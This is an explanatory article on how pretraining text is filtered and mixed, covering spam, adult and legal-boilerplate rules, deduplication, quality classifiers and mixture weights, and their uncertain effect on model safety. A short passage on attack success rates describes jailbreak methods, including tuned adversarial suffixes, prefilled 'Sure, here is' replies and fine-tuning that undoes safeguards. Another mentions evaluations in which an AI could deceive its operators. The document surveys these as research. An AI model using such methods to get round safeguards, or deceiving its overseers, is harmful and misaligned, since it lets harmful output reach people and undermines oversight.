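# Filtering and Mixing Pretraining Text for Safety: Spam, Adult Content, Legal Boilerplate and Document Formats

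## What is a pretraining corpus, and how is its content chosen?

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text on which a language model first learns to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word. Most of that text comes from the public web. Developers discard most web pages and decide how much of the remainder should be science, fiction, forum discussions or shopping pages. They make these choices mainly to make models more accurate, but some researchers now ask whether the choices also affect safety.

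At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens before it. Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Training adjusts the model's parameters (often billions of numbers) to make the average penalty over the corpus as small as possible. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues note in *The FineWeb Datasets*, which describes an open web corpus built at the company Hugging Face, that a user can pose almost any task as the beginning of a text, so that a good continuation is the answer. For example, a good continuation of an English sentence followed by "in French, this is" would be its French translation.

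A model lowers the penalty by predicting text well, whether or not the text is true, useful or decent. Predicting the boiling point of water lowers it, and so does predicting the wording of a cookie notice that recurs on a million sites or the next insult in an abusive forum thread. Training therefore pushes the model to learn whatever regularities the corpus contains, including unwanted ones.

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public records of the whole sequence, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. It describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then midtraining, a later stage of pretraining on a smaller, chosen set of text, here 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering. A further short stage on long documents produces the base model,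 which can continue text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant using examples of good replies, preferences between replies and rewards for correct answers. For the largest Olmo 3 model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The two phases overlap in content, since the team had already included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data.

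### From crawled page to training text

Suppose a cooking site publishes a recipe for lentil soup. Common Crawl, a public archive that has saved snapshots of the web since 2007, stores a copy of the page. Developers make most open corpora from this archive. Because the page is stored as code, a program first extracts the text and tries to remove boilerplate, the standard text that sites repeat, such as menus, cookie notices and terms of service. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made text files, but Penedo and colleagues found that these kept too much menu text, so they used the raw pages instead.

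Next, the pipeline checks the page's web address against a blocklist of spam and adult sites. A language classifier then scores how likely the text is to be English, and FineWeb keeps pages that score 0.65 or more. Heuristic filters, which are fixed rules, then drop text based on surface features such as length, repetition or stock spam phrases. These rules can have unintended effects. For example, the older corpus C4 kept only lines that end in a punctuation mark, which would remove most ingredient lists from recipes but leave the instructions.

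The soup recipe probably exists in several versions, because cooking sites copy from one another. To remove exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. To find near-copies, it compares overlapping runs of words, and FineWeb aims to catch pages that are at least 75% similar. A quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by how closely they resemble text judged good, then rates the remaining version. In Olmo 3, the page is grouped with others of similar subject and quality, and each group has a weight that sets how often training draws on it. The model may therefore train on the recipe once, several times or not at all.

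Ettinger and colleagues give the number of web documents left at each point:

| Point in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After blocklist, heuristic filters and language filter | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mixture | 3.15 billion |

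About one in eighty crawled documents is used to train the model. Filtering causes the biggest drop, but it also removes every page not in English, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much of the web is junk.

Pipelines apply these steps in different orders, which affects the percentage of documents each step removes. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact copies early, reducing 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies a blocklist of spam and adult addresses, which 94.5% of the documents pass. The same blocklist might well remove a different share of the raw crawl. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, describes a newer pipeline for the open project Marin, which merges 152 existing open datasets instead of starting from a crawl. Most of the text comes from a few large organisations, so the result also reflects their earlier decisions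 about what to keep.

### Topic, format and mixture

The lentil soup page has a topic, which is what it is about, and a format, which is the kind of document it is. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) defined 24 topics and 24 formats for web pages in *Organize the Web* and trained small classifiers to assign them. The recipe's topic is "Food & Dining" and its format is "Tutorial", since it takes the reader through a series of steps. Neither label predicts the other well. Their overlap was about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means that topic and format are independent and 1 means that each determines the other.

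Adult content is a topic in this scheme, and can take the form of a story, a product page or a forum thread. Spam and legal notices, such as privacy policies and terms of service, are formats. A research paper on contract law has a legal topic but is not a legal notice. Automatic sorting tends to miss formats. When Wettig and colleagues had an algorithm group unlabeled pages by similarity, the groups followed topic much more closely than format. The Olmo 3 team sorted its web text by topic alone.

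A mixture is the share of training tokens that a developer draws from each topic, format or source. Developers can adjust these shares as well as delete text. If *N* tokens of some kind of text are available and the developer gives that kind a share *w* of a training run of *T* tokens, the model reads each available token *wT/N* times on average. An average of zero means the text is deleted, below one means the model sees only a sample, and above one means it sees repeats. The token counts that Ettinger and colleagues publish for Olmo 3 imply averages of about 0.55 for web pages, 3 for program code and 4.5 for mathematical web pages. They also vary the average with quality. In one illustration, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and repeat the top 5% seven times.

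Deleting one kind of text always changes the mixture too, because everything else then makes up a larger share. It also leaves fewer tokens to train on. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deleted documents related to dangerous biology, and kept every run at 550 billion tokens by letting the filtered models go slightly more than once through the remaining text. If a kind of text is reduced instead of deleted, a model can still learn to recognise it from the examples that remain, while a model that sees none would have to infer it from other material. Filters miss some documents, so in practice deletion often leaves a very low share rather than none.

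Developers mostly set the mixture weights by experiment. The Olmo 3 and Marin teams each trained many very small models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts benchmark performance from the weights, and looked for weights that the formula predicted would perform well. Any effect on a model's behaviour is incidental, because the weights are chosen for benchmark performance.

### Accuracy, knowledge and conduct

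Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly on benchmarks, which are fixed test sets covering areas such as school subjects and everyday reasoning. To compare corpora, Penedo and colleagues trained models that differed only in their data, mostly with 1.71 billion parameters and about 28 billion training tokens each, and averaged their scores over eight benchmarks. They trained two models per corpus, on different random samples, to reduce the effect of chance. Test questions and answers also circulate online, and a model trained on them can score well without having the skill being tested, a problem called leakage. Held warns that even the part of a dataset labelled as training data may contain a benchmark's test set. The Marin pipeline searches for runs of 13 words that match benchmark text and drops every document it flags.

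In these experiments, "knowledge" means knowledge of one subject, usually one the developer would prefer to keep out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues measure it with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for knowledge useful in biological attacks. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can score above chance just by learning how people write test questions. The team therefore made two stricter versions. One leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other presents each option separately and checks which one the model gives the highest probability.

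Conduct is how a model tends to behave, and researchers measure it in several ways that need not agree. For base models, they usually use a toxicity score, an automatic rating of how likely readers are to see a text as insulting, profane, threatening or sexually explicit. They have the model continue a set of prompts and then score the continuations. The standard tool has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a number between 0 and 1. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the service. They complain, among other things, that Jigsaw retrained the scoring model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, so scores from different years are hard to compare. Researchers will soon be unable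 to rerun the scores, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

After a model has had post-training, experimenters more often test it by sending it harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share of these requests that the model declines. To identify refusals, a program can search the replies for stock apologies, or a second model can judge whether each reply gives real help. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from both methods. Both depend on the requests being harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Answering that request does no harm, but it lowers the model's refusal rate and so makes the model look less safe.

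The attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that succeed. An attempt may be a plain request, which most models with safety training refuse. Li and colleagues rank the stronger attacks by how hard they are to resist. An attacker can add text that an algorithm has tuned to prevent a refusal to the prompt, or write the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is", for the model to continue. Fine-tuning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters by training it further, is the hardest to resist.

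These rates depend heavily on the number of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova and colleagues analyze a published comparison in which one method had 392 replies per request to choose from and the other had one. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%.

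Some studies instead test for misaligned choices. Experimenters give the model an invented situation, such as one where an AI system could deceive its operators, and count how often it picks the harmful option. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares the misalignment of models trained on different mixtures and checks whether the differences last through further training. A model's choices in written scenarios may not reliably predict what it would do with real tools over a long task.

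### Why the corpus might matter for safety

Developers do most of their safety work in post-training. The argument for also working on the corpus is that post-training seems to cover up behaviour more than it removes it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained the small model GPT-2 medium to avoid toxic output, then examined its internals. They found that the model still had the toxic capabilities from pretraining but bypassed them, and that a simple intervention brought the toxic behaviour back. O'Brien and colleagues add that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can undo existing safeguards against tampering. This is most serious for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them and the developer can't recall them. The hope is that an attacker will find it much harder to bring out something the model never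 learned.

Others doubt that keeping a model ignorant of harmful material is a good way to make it behave well. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model needs some toxic text to form a distinct concept of toxicity, and that post-training can then steer it away from that concept with less damage to everything else. *Beyond Safe Data* adds that a model can work out harmful answers from harmless text. For example, a model that has learned that a drug can cause heart failure may be able to name that drug to someone who wants to cause it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the two sides disagree partly because they are trying to suppress different things, and that deleting text can suppress precise knowledge found in only a small part of the corpus, but not broad tendencies such as rudeness or a readiness to comply.

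## Which rules remove spam, adult pages and legal boilerplate?

Legal boilerplate usually takes up a few lines of an otherwise useful page, while adult content often fills a whole website. Spam can appear anywhere, but its wording tends to be repetitive or garbled. Developers therefore use phrases to find legal text, web addresses or vocabulary to find adult text, and simple word statistics to find spam.

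### Legal boilerplate

Many current rules go back to C4, a corpus that Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built from the April 2019 crawl and described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They found that most of the extracted text was gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates rather than natural language. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists the phrases C4 uses to identify legal notices, including "terms of use", "privacy policy" and "cookie policy". The pipeline deletes each line that contains one of these phrases and keeps the rest of the page.

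In text extracted from a web page, a line is often a whole paragraph, so a news report on data protection could lose every paragraph that mentions a privacy policy. A page made up entirely of terms of service might survive, because most of its clauses contain none of the filtered phrases. Another C4 rule catches some of these pages by keeping only one copy of any three consecutive sentences that occur more than once in the corpus. Sites that adapt their terms from a shared template will have many such passages in common.

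Newer rules are more specific. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) describes the data behind ELMOD, a small German and English model for phones. The filter settings pair "cookie" with words such as "policy", "browser" and the German for "agreed", so a line about baking cookies would presumably pass. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's pipeline that cuts eleven kinds of boilerplate line. If the cuts remove more than 5% of a page's tokens, the pipeline discards the whole page, on the view that the rest is unlikely to be coherent.

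The program that extracts the text matters at least as much as these rules. Gowtham and colleagues ran several extractors on the same 10,000 crawl files. Resiliparse produced 54.6 billion English tokens, and the stricter Trafilatura produced 35.5 billion. Much of the difference is presumably menus and notices, though strict extraction can also lose real text. A small model trained on Trafilatura's output scored higher on benchmarks (43.3% against 40.9%), but the extraction took seven times as long, and the team chose a faster program for its final pipeline.

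### Adult pages

C4's rule for adult text is much harsher than its rule for legal notices. It deletes any page that contains even one word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Longer pages are more likely to fail. Suppose that one word in 10,000 of harmless writing is on the list, and that such words occur independently. A page of *n* words then passes with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which is 95% for 500 words and 61% for 5,000. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released a version of C4 made without the word list, so other researchers can check what writing the list removed and whose it was.

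A blocklist removes pages by web address, whatever their wording. The usual choice is UT1, which *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes as a set of lists that schools use to control internet access. Each list covers a theme, such as adult sites, gambling or blogs. People and automated searches add addresses, and the maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates the lists two or three times a week. The adult list had about 3.7 million entries in 2022.

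A list of banned domains can also catch harmless sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports a test of about 4.6 million banned domains, nearly all of them adult sites, on 832 million pages. The list matched 0.73% of the pages. The team inspected every domain with more than 4,000 matches and found fewer than 100 harmless ones, including pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms. Each had so many pages that together they made up a significant part of what the list removed, so the team took them off the list by hand.

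Coverage also varies by language. To catch more Japanese sites than UT1 does, *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) also blocked every site where more than one page in 200 contained a banned expression. Unlike most of the rules here, this one was meant from the start to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained models, so the researchers accepted that it would block many harmless sites.

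ELMOD combines UT1 with a third approach, a limit on the proportion of bad words. The pipeline deletes a page if more than one in 200 of its words (0.5%) is listed. Gold and colleagues use the same public list as C4, in German and English, and chose a proportion so that an isolated swear word wouldn't get a page deleted. That works for long pages, since a 1,000-word article can contain five listed words. But a page shorter than 200 words is deleted for a single one, which is as strict as C4's rule.

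Gowtham and colleagues dropped C4's word rule. Standard page-level filters that included the rule left 23.4 billion tokens after duplicate removal, and a 530-million-parameter model trained on a sample of them averaged 44.2% on benchmarks. The final FLUX filters left 27.2 billion tokens, and the model averaged 45.5%. The word rule isn't necessary for good benchmark scores, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the team added six new line-level rules in the same step. The team also didn't measure toxicity or refusals.

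### Spam

A spam page for replica watches might repeat "cheap watches" forty times, list brand names without ever using the word "the", and end with a row of link previews truncated with ellipses. A different rule covers each of these features.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) explains the repetition and stop-word filters. The repetition filter, which comes from the data pipeline for an earlier model, Gopher, splits a document into lines, paragraphs or short runs of words and drops the document if too high a fraction of these pieces are duplicates. The stop-word filter requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Ordinary English prose meets this requirement within a sentence or two, but a string of product names may not meet it.

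The third kind of rule counts symbols. ELMOD's pipeline limits bullet points and ellipses, and FLUX's checks for unclosed brackets. C4's pipeline deletes every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in code and rare in prose. These rules take little compute, but they can't separate bad writing from writing that isn't ordinary prose. Reflection applied a standard set of heuristic filters to web pages about mathematics, code and science that it had already selected for training. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large open-weight model built for coding and reasoning, the filters would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens in each of the three groups, about 1.8 trillion in all. Reflection therefore sorts technical pages out first and applies separate rules to them.

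Spammers often publish the same text on many sites, so duplicate removal catches a good deal of it. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, and pipelines use a shortcut called MinHash. For each document, a program computes a set of short codes from its overlapping runs of words. The method makes any one code agree between two documents with a probability equal to their similarity *s*, the share of word runs that they have in common. ELMOD's settings put the codes into 9 groups of 13, and two documents become a suspected match if all 13 codes agree in at least one group. The probability of that is

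1 − (1 − *s*^13)^9.

The chance of a match is about 8% for documents that are 70% similar, 40% at 80% and 93% at 90%. A spammer who rewrites a fifth of each copy would therefore escape detection more often than not. The pipeline also keeps one document from each group of copies, so duplicate removal reduces the share of spam in the corpus but doesn't eliminate any particular message.

*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025), which builds an open corpus mainly from permissively licensed text, applies the same idea within a single page. It deletes repeated sentences from each document and discards the document if more than 75% of its sentences are duplicates.

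### How much text the rules keep

Mohri and colleagues measured several filters on a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They used code from DCLM, an open project for comparing ways to select training text.

| Filter | Share of tokens left | How the team applied it |
|---|---|---|
| English filter | 28.2% | Alone, to the whole sample |
| Repetition filter | 45.3% | Alone, to the whole sample |
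| Stop-word filter | 50.4% | Alone, to the whole sample |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | The three filters above plus similar ones |
| Full DCLM pipeline | 2.1% | RefinedWeb rules, duplicate removal and a quality classifier |

The first three figures each show the effect of one filter on the full sample, not of filters applied in sequence. If the three filters rejected text independently, together they would leave 6.4% of the sample (0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504). But 13% survives these filters and several further rules, so the filters must overlap heavily in what they reject. A page in Turkish, for instance, fails the English filter and probably the stop-word filter too, so the 50.4% partly reflects language.

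The RefinedWeb rules keep a little under half of the text that passes the English filter. Duplicate removal and the quality classifier then discard about five sixths of what remains. The same pipeline keeps only about 1% of the full Common Crawl, probably because a full crawl contains many more duplicates than a small random sample. Mohri and colleagues made these measurements for an experiment in which large models, after enough training, learned more from the unfiltered sample than from any filtered version.

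Gold and colleagues did apply their rules in sequence, to one crawl, so each of their percentages refers to what the previous step left. They count documents instead of tokens:

| ELMOD step | Documents kept from the previous step |
|---|---|
| German only | 0.8% |
| Line rules | 83.3% |
| Document rules (length, stop words, symbols) | 23.3% |
| UT1 address list | 98.9% |
| Limit on bad words | 99.1% |
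| Duplicate removal | 51.1% |

The two adult filters together removed only about 2% of the documents that reached them. This figure doesn't estimate how much of the German web is adult content, because the earlier rules had already discarded more than three quarters of the German pages, possibly including many adult ones. The adult filters removed far less text than the general rules on length, symbols and duplicates.

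### One page, three pipelines

Suppose a hospital publishes a 600-word article about cancer screening and a 150-word summary of it. Each contains one word from the obscene-word list, the same anatomical term in both, and ends with the same 24-word cookie notice. ELMOD takes only German pages from the crawl, so for ELMOD, suppose both pages are translated into German. Assume that each pipeline's line rules remove only the notice, and that both pages pass every rule not mentioned here.

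| Pipeline | 600-word article | 150-word summary |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Deleted, because one listed word is enough | Deleted, for the same reason |
| ELMOD | Kept, since 0.17% of its words are on the list | Deleted, since 0.67% of its words are on the list |
| FLUX | Kept, since the notice was 3.8% of the page | Deleted, since the notice was 13.8% of the page |

C4's pipeline removes the cookie notice but still deletes the article. ELMOD's and FLUX's pipelines both keep the article and delete the summary, ELMOD's because of the anatomical word and FLUX's because of the cookie notice. If the hospital removed the notice, FLUX's pipeline would keep both pages, and the other two results wouldn't change. None of the three pipelines' decisions depends on the quality of the medical advice.

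### What still gets through

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, audited a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every page in five categories of harm. A page counts as "toxic" if it promotes or enables the harm (e.g. a guide to buying drugs online) and as "topical" if it only discusses it (e.g. a policy debate about drug laws).

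| Category | Common Crawl, toxic | C4, toxic | FineWeb, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Sexual content, which the filtering rules target, fell sharply in both filtered corpora. What remained was also milder. Explicit pornography dominated the sexual pages in Common Crawl, while about half of those in C4 and FineWeb were racy descriptions of people. No other category fell consistently. FineWeb's total share across all categories is almost the same as the raw crawl's, because a higher share of self-harm and misinformation pages nearly offset the drop in pornography. Word lists and adult blocklists don't target a fluent article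 recommending extreme dieting, and rules against garbled text favour it. However, these are shares of the pages that remain, and FineWeb discards most of the crawl, so a higher share can still mean far fewer pages.

The share of topical pages also rose, from 3.4% of Common Crawl to 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of news, health and legal pages in the filtered corpora. They want developers to keep topical pages and remove only toxic ones.

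The small percentages may be unreliable. The team checked the model's labels against 491 pages that two experts had judged. The experts agreed with 87% of the model's toxic labels, and the model found 79% of the pages they considered toxic. But up to a third of the test pages were toxic, compared with perhaps one in 25 in an ordinary crawl. When harmful pages are that rare, even a low rate of false positives can account for much of the total. The self-harm figures are the least reliable. Only 59% of the model's toxic labels in that category were right, and the test set had just 12 pages that the experts considered toxic in it. FineWeb's apparent rise in self-harm content may therefore be partly a labelling error.

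Definitions matter even more. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites an earlier audit of Common Crawl by Luccioni and Viviano, which found sexually explicit content on about 2% of pages and hate speech on 2–6%. Mendu and colleagues found a similar share of sexually explicit pages but at most a tenth as much hate speech. Luccioni and Viviano's audit relied on keywords, which also match pages that quote or report abuse.

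Altemir Marinas and colleagues built a search engine to search whole corpora instead of sampling pages. They indexed about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb. A Swiss project had already filtered this text further to train its own model. Exact searches for slurs and curses from a published dictionary returned an average of about 5,300 hits per term in German, 4,500 in French and 5,300 in Italian. These counts don't show what share of the pages is harmful.

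The top search results for a German phrase meaning "shut your face" include a translation page, a joke encyclopedia and a band's souvenir mug. They also include strings of keywords on a site with a plainly pornographic address, so at least one page got past both the adult and the spam rules. In another corpus, which a classifier had selected for educational value, the team searched for "vaccines cause autism". Some of the pages they found make the claim and others refute it, so a filter that relied on those words would delete both.

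### What developers disclose

Altemir Marinas and colleagues argue that such checks matter most for open-weight models, because their developers can't screen the output. Developers of open models vary in what they publish about their filters. The ELMOD team gives its word list, its threshold and the number of documents removed, so another team could repeat the step. Nguyen and colleagues state in one sentence of their main text that they filter MixtureVitae with keyword blocklists, adapted from earlier projects, to remove obscene and adult material and content related to child sexual abuse.

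The MixtureVitae paper reports a safety test of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on MixtureVitae and three other corpora, measuring attack success rates on three sets of prompts. The MixtureVitae model had the lowest rate on one set (8.1%, against 9.0% to 12.8%), the highest on another (28.2%, against 21.0% to 24.7%) and the second highest on the third. The corpora differ in far more than their adult filters, and MixtureVitae includes a large amount of instruction data, so these results can't be attributed to the blocklists.

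Reflection reports that it filtered "not safe for work" content and personal data out of Beam's pretraining text, but gives no removal rates. It describes quality filtering in much more detail. The company started with 111 trillion tokens of web text, excluding pages in other languages. Removing duplicates reduced this to 52.7 trillion, heuristic filters then reduced it to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers reduced it to 9.7 trillion.

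## How do quality classifiers and mixture weights change what is left?

Developers use quality classifiers and mixture weights to choose among the pages that pass the fixed rules. They usually tune both for accuracy, so any change in the amount of pornography, fiction or forum argument is a side effect.

### What gets past the rules

Wettig and colleagues started with 1.64 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, which the RefinedWeb rules and duplicate removal reduced to 200 billion. To count what remained, they labeled each page with one of their 24 topics and one of their 24 formats.

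Labelling every page with a large language model would have cost far too much, so the team used a large model to train a small one, a technique called distillation. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pages. The team shuffled the list of categories for each page because the order affects the model's answers. They then trained a classifier with 140 million parameters, first on a million cheaper labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 of the labels from the 405B model.

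On test pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the small classifier assigned the same topic 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time. The large model's own labels change on 2–3% of these pages when the categories are listed in a different order. Errors matter most for rare categories. Legal notices make up 0.6% of the corpus, so if the classifier wrongly gave that label to 0.2% of the corpus, a third of the category would be mislabeled.

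Spam and advertisements make up 2.2% of the 200 billion tokens, legal notices 0.6% and adult content 1.1%. The largest formats are personal blogs, at 22.9%, and product pages, at 11.5%. Spam and legal notices are also formats, and each page has only one format, so together they make up 2.8%, or 5.6 billion tokens. Adult content is a topic and accounts for 2.2 billion tokens, but some adult pages are also spam, so the three categories cover at most 7.8 billion tokens. If topic and format were independent, only about 60 million tokens of adult content would also be spam or legal notices. The true overlap is probably larger, because pornographic sites tend to attract spam.

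The legal figure covers only pages that are mainly legal text. A cookie notice under a recipe doesn't count, because the classifier labels each page by its most prominent format.

### How a regression picks the weights

*REGMIX* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses results from many tiny models to predict the best mixture for a large one. The method assumes that if one mixture beats another for tiny models, it will also do so for large ones. The Olmo 3 and Marin teams use a similar method.

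Liu and colleagues trained 512 models of one million parameters each on different mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile, an older open corpus, and fitted a formula to the results. They used the formula to rank 64 new mixtures for models a thousand times larger. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the same order. Human intuition was less reliable than the formula, since web text had a stronger positive correlation with benchmark results than sources with a better reputation, such as Wikipedia, or any other source.

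Wettig and colleagues adapted the method to their topics and formats. For topics, it works as follows:

1. They draw 512 random mixtures. The draws start from the corpus's own shares, flattened so that rare topics appear more often.
2. They train a model with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of each mixture. They then measure its penalty on the correct answers to two benchmarks. MMLU asks questions about school and professional subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.
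3. They fit a regression, here a large set of decision trees, that takes the 24 weights and predicts the penalty. In a check on 50 mixtures left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of about 0.9.
4. They search for the mixture with the lowest predicted penalty. A program tries half a million candidates, moves the search towards the best ones and repeats this 15 times.

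The penalty in the second step is −log₂ *p* divided by the length of the answer in bytes. This measure, called bits per byte, gives a graded signal even when a model is too small to answer reliably.

Two limits keep the search realistic. No topic may exceed 6.5 times its share of the corpus, because the team selects 30 billion tokens out of 200 billion and a larger increase could require repeating text. The search also minimises not just the predicted penalty *f*(*π*) of a mixture *π* but

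*f*(*π*) + 0.002 × KL(*p* ‖ *π*).

The KL term measures how far the mixture is from the corpus's shares *p*. It is zero when the two are equal and grows when the mixture nearly eliminates something common in the corpus.

The team repeats the procedure for formats. There are 576 combinations of topic and format, too many for a reliable search, so they multiply the two sets of weights:

*P*(topic, format) = *P*(topic) × *P*(format).

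For example, the weights tuned for both benchmarks are 25.5% for science and technology and 20.3% for tutorials. Multiplying them gives science and technology tutorials a target of 5.2% of the training text, or about 1.6 billion tokens. But if topic and format are independent in the corpus, it contains only about 0.3 billion tokens of these tutorials. When a category has too little text to meet its target, the team uses every available document in it and takes more from the other categories to fill the gap.

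### What the weights do for accuracy

Tuning the mixture weights for MMLU raises the share of academic writing 6.2-fold, while tuning them for HellaSwag lowers it and raises the share of tutorials 5.7-fold. Tuning for both benchmarks raises tutorials 5.7-fold and academic writing 6.3-fold, and cuts spam to about zero and legal notices from 0.6% to 0.1%.

Wettig and colleagues then trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each and averaged their accuracy over nine benchmarks, seven of which were not used in the tuning. They compared the mixture weights with two well-known quality classifiers, one from FineWeb-Edu (an educational subset of FineWeb) and one from the DCLM project.

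| How the team chose the training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the 200 billion tokens | 51.6% |
| Topic weights | 53.7% |
| Format weights | 53.4% |
| Topic and format weights | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 54.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier with both weights | 56.2% |
| DCLM classifier | 55.1% |
| DCLM classifier with both weights | 56.1% |

Mixture weights alone did about as well as the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and combining the two did better than either. The combined method used the weights to decide how many tokens to take from each category and the classifier to pick the best pages within it. This corrected a weakness of the classifier on HellaSwag, where the model scored 56.0% with FineWeb-Edu selection alone, worse than with a random sample (57.5%). Adding the weights raised the score to 62.5%.

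A quality classifier changes the mix of topics and formats even when nobody sets mixture weights. To measure how much of the benefit comes from this change, researchers matched the topic and format shares produced by two classifiers, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, but picked pages at random within each category. This gave 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain but only 35% of DCLM's. So the FineWeb-Edu classifier works mostly by favouring certain kinds of page, while the DCLM classifier depends more on which pages it selects within each kind.

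Both classifiers, and to a lesser extent mixture weights, make models worse at predicting ordinary web text because the models train on a less typical sample of the web. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among, so lower is better. On text held back from the 200-billion-token corpus, perplexity was 12.1 for the model trained on a random sample, 12.6 with weights alone, 14.0 with the DCLM classifier and 14.7 with the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

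### Why "quality" doesn't mean "safe"

The next table shows how each method changes the share of seven kinds of text. A value of 2 means the share doubles, and 0 means it falls to almost nothing.

| Kind of text | Share of corpus | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier | Weights for MMLU | Weights for HellaSwag | Weights for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 1.1% | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
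| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Legal notices | 0.6% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 6.3 |

All five methods reduce spam and legal notices, but their effects on adult content differ. The FineWeb-Edu classifier removes nearly all of it, while the DCLM classifier slightly raises its share. Two corpora that developers would both call high-quality can therefore contain very different amounts of pornography.

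The DCLM classifier removed most adult text, even though adult text's share of the data rose 1.2-fold. The team kept 30 billion of 200 billion tokens, or 15%. Adult text passed at 1.2 times that rate, so about 18% of it survived. By the same calculation, about 22% of comment sections and 43% of creative writing survived.

Quality classifiers favour different pages because developers trained them to recognise different things. The FineWeb-Edu classifier predicts how a large Llama model would rate a web page's educational value. Pornography and advertisements teach very little, so they score low. Filtering by this score raises the share of science and technology 3.8-fold and of health 2.2-fold. A clear lesson on a dangerous subject would presumably score well too, because the score reflects how much a page teaches, not what someone could do with the lesson.

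The DCLM classifier scores pages by their single words and word pairs. Its developers trained it to recognise text that resembles a reference set, which consists mostly of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4, plus posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Comment threads and stories probably share much of this fluent, conversational wording, while product lists and privacy policies don't. Much adult text consists of stories and chat, which would explain why it passes slightly more often than average. The training favours text that resembles helpful answers but doesn't penalise text for being sexual or abusive.

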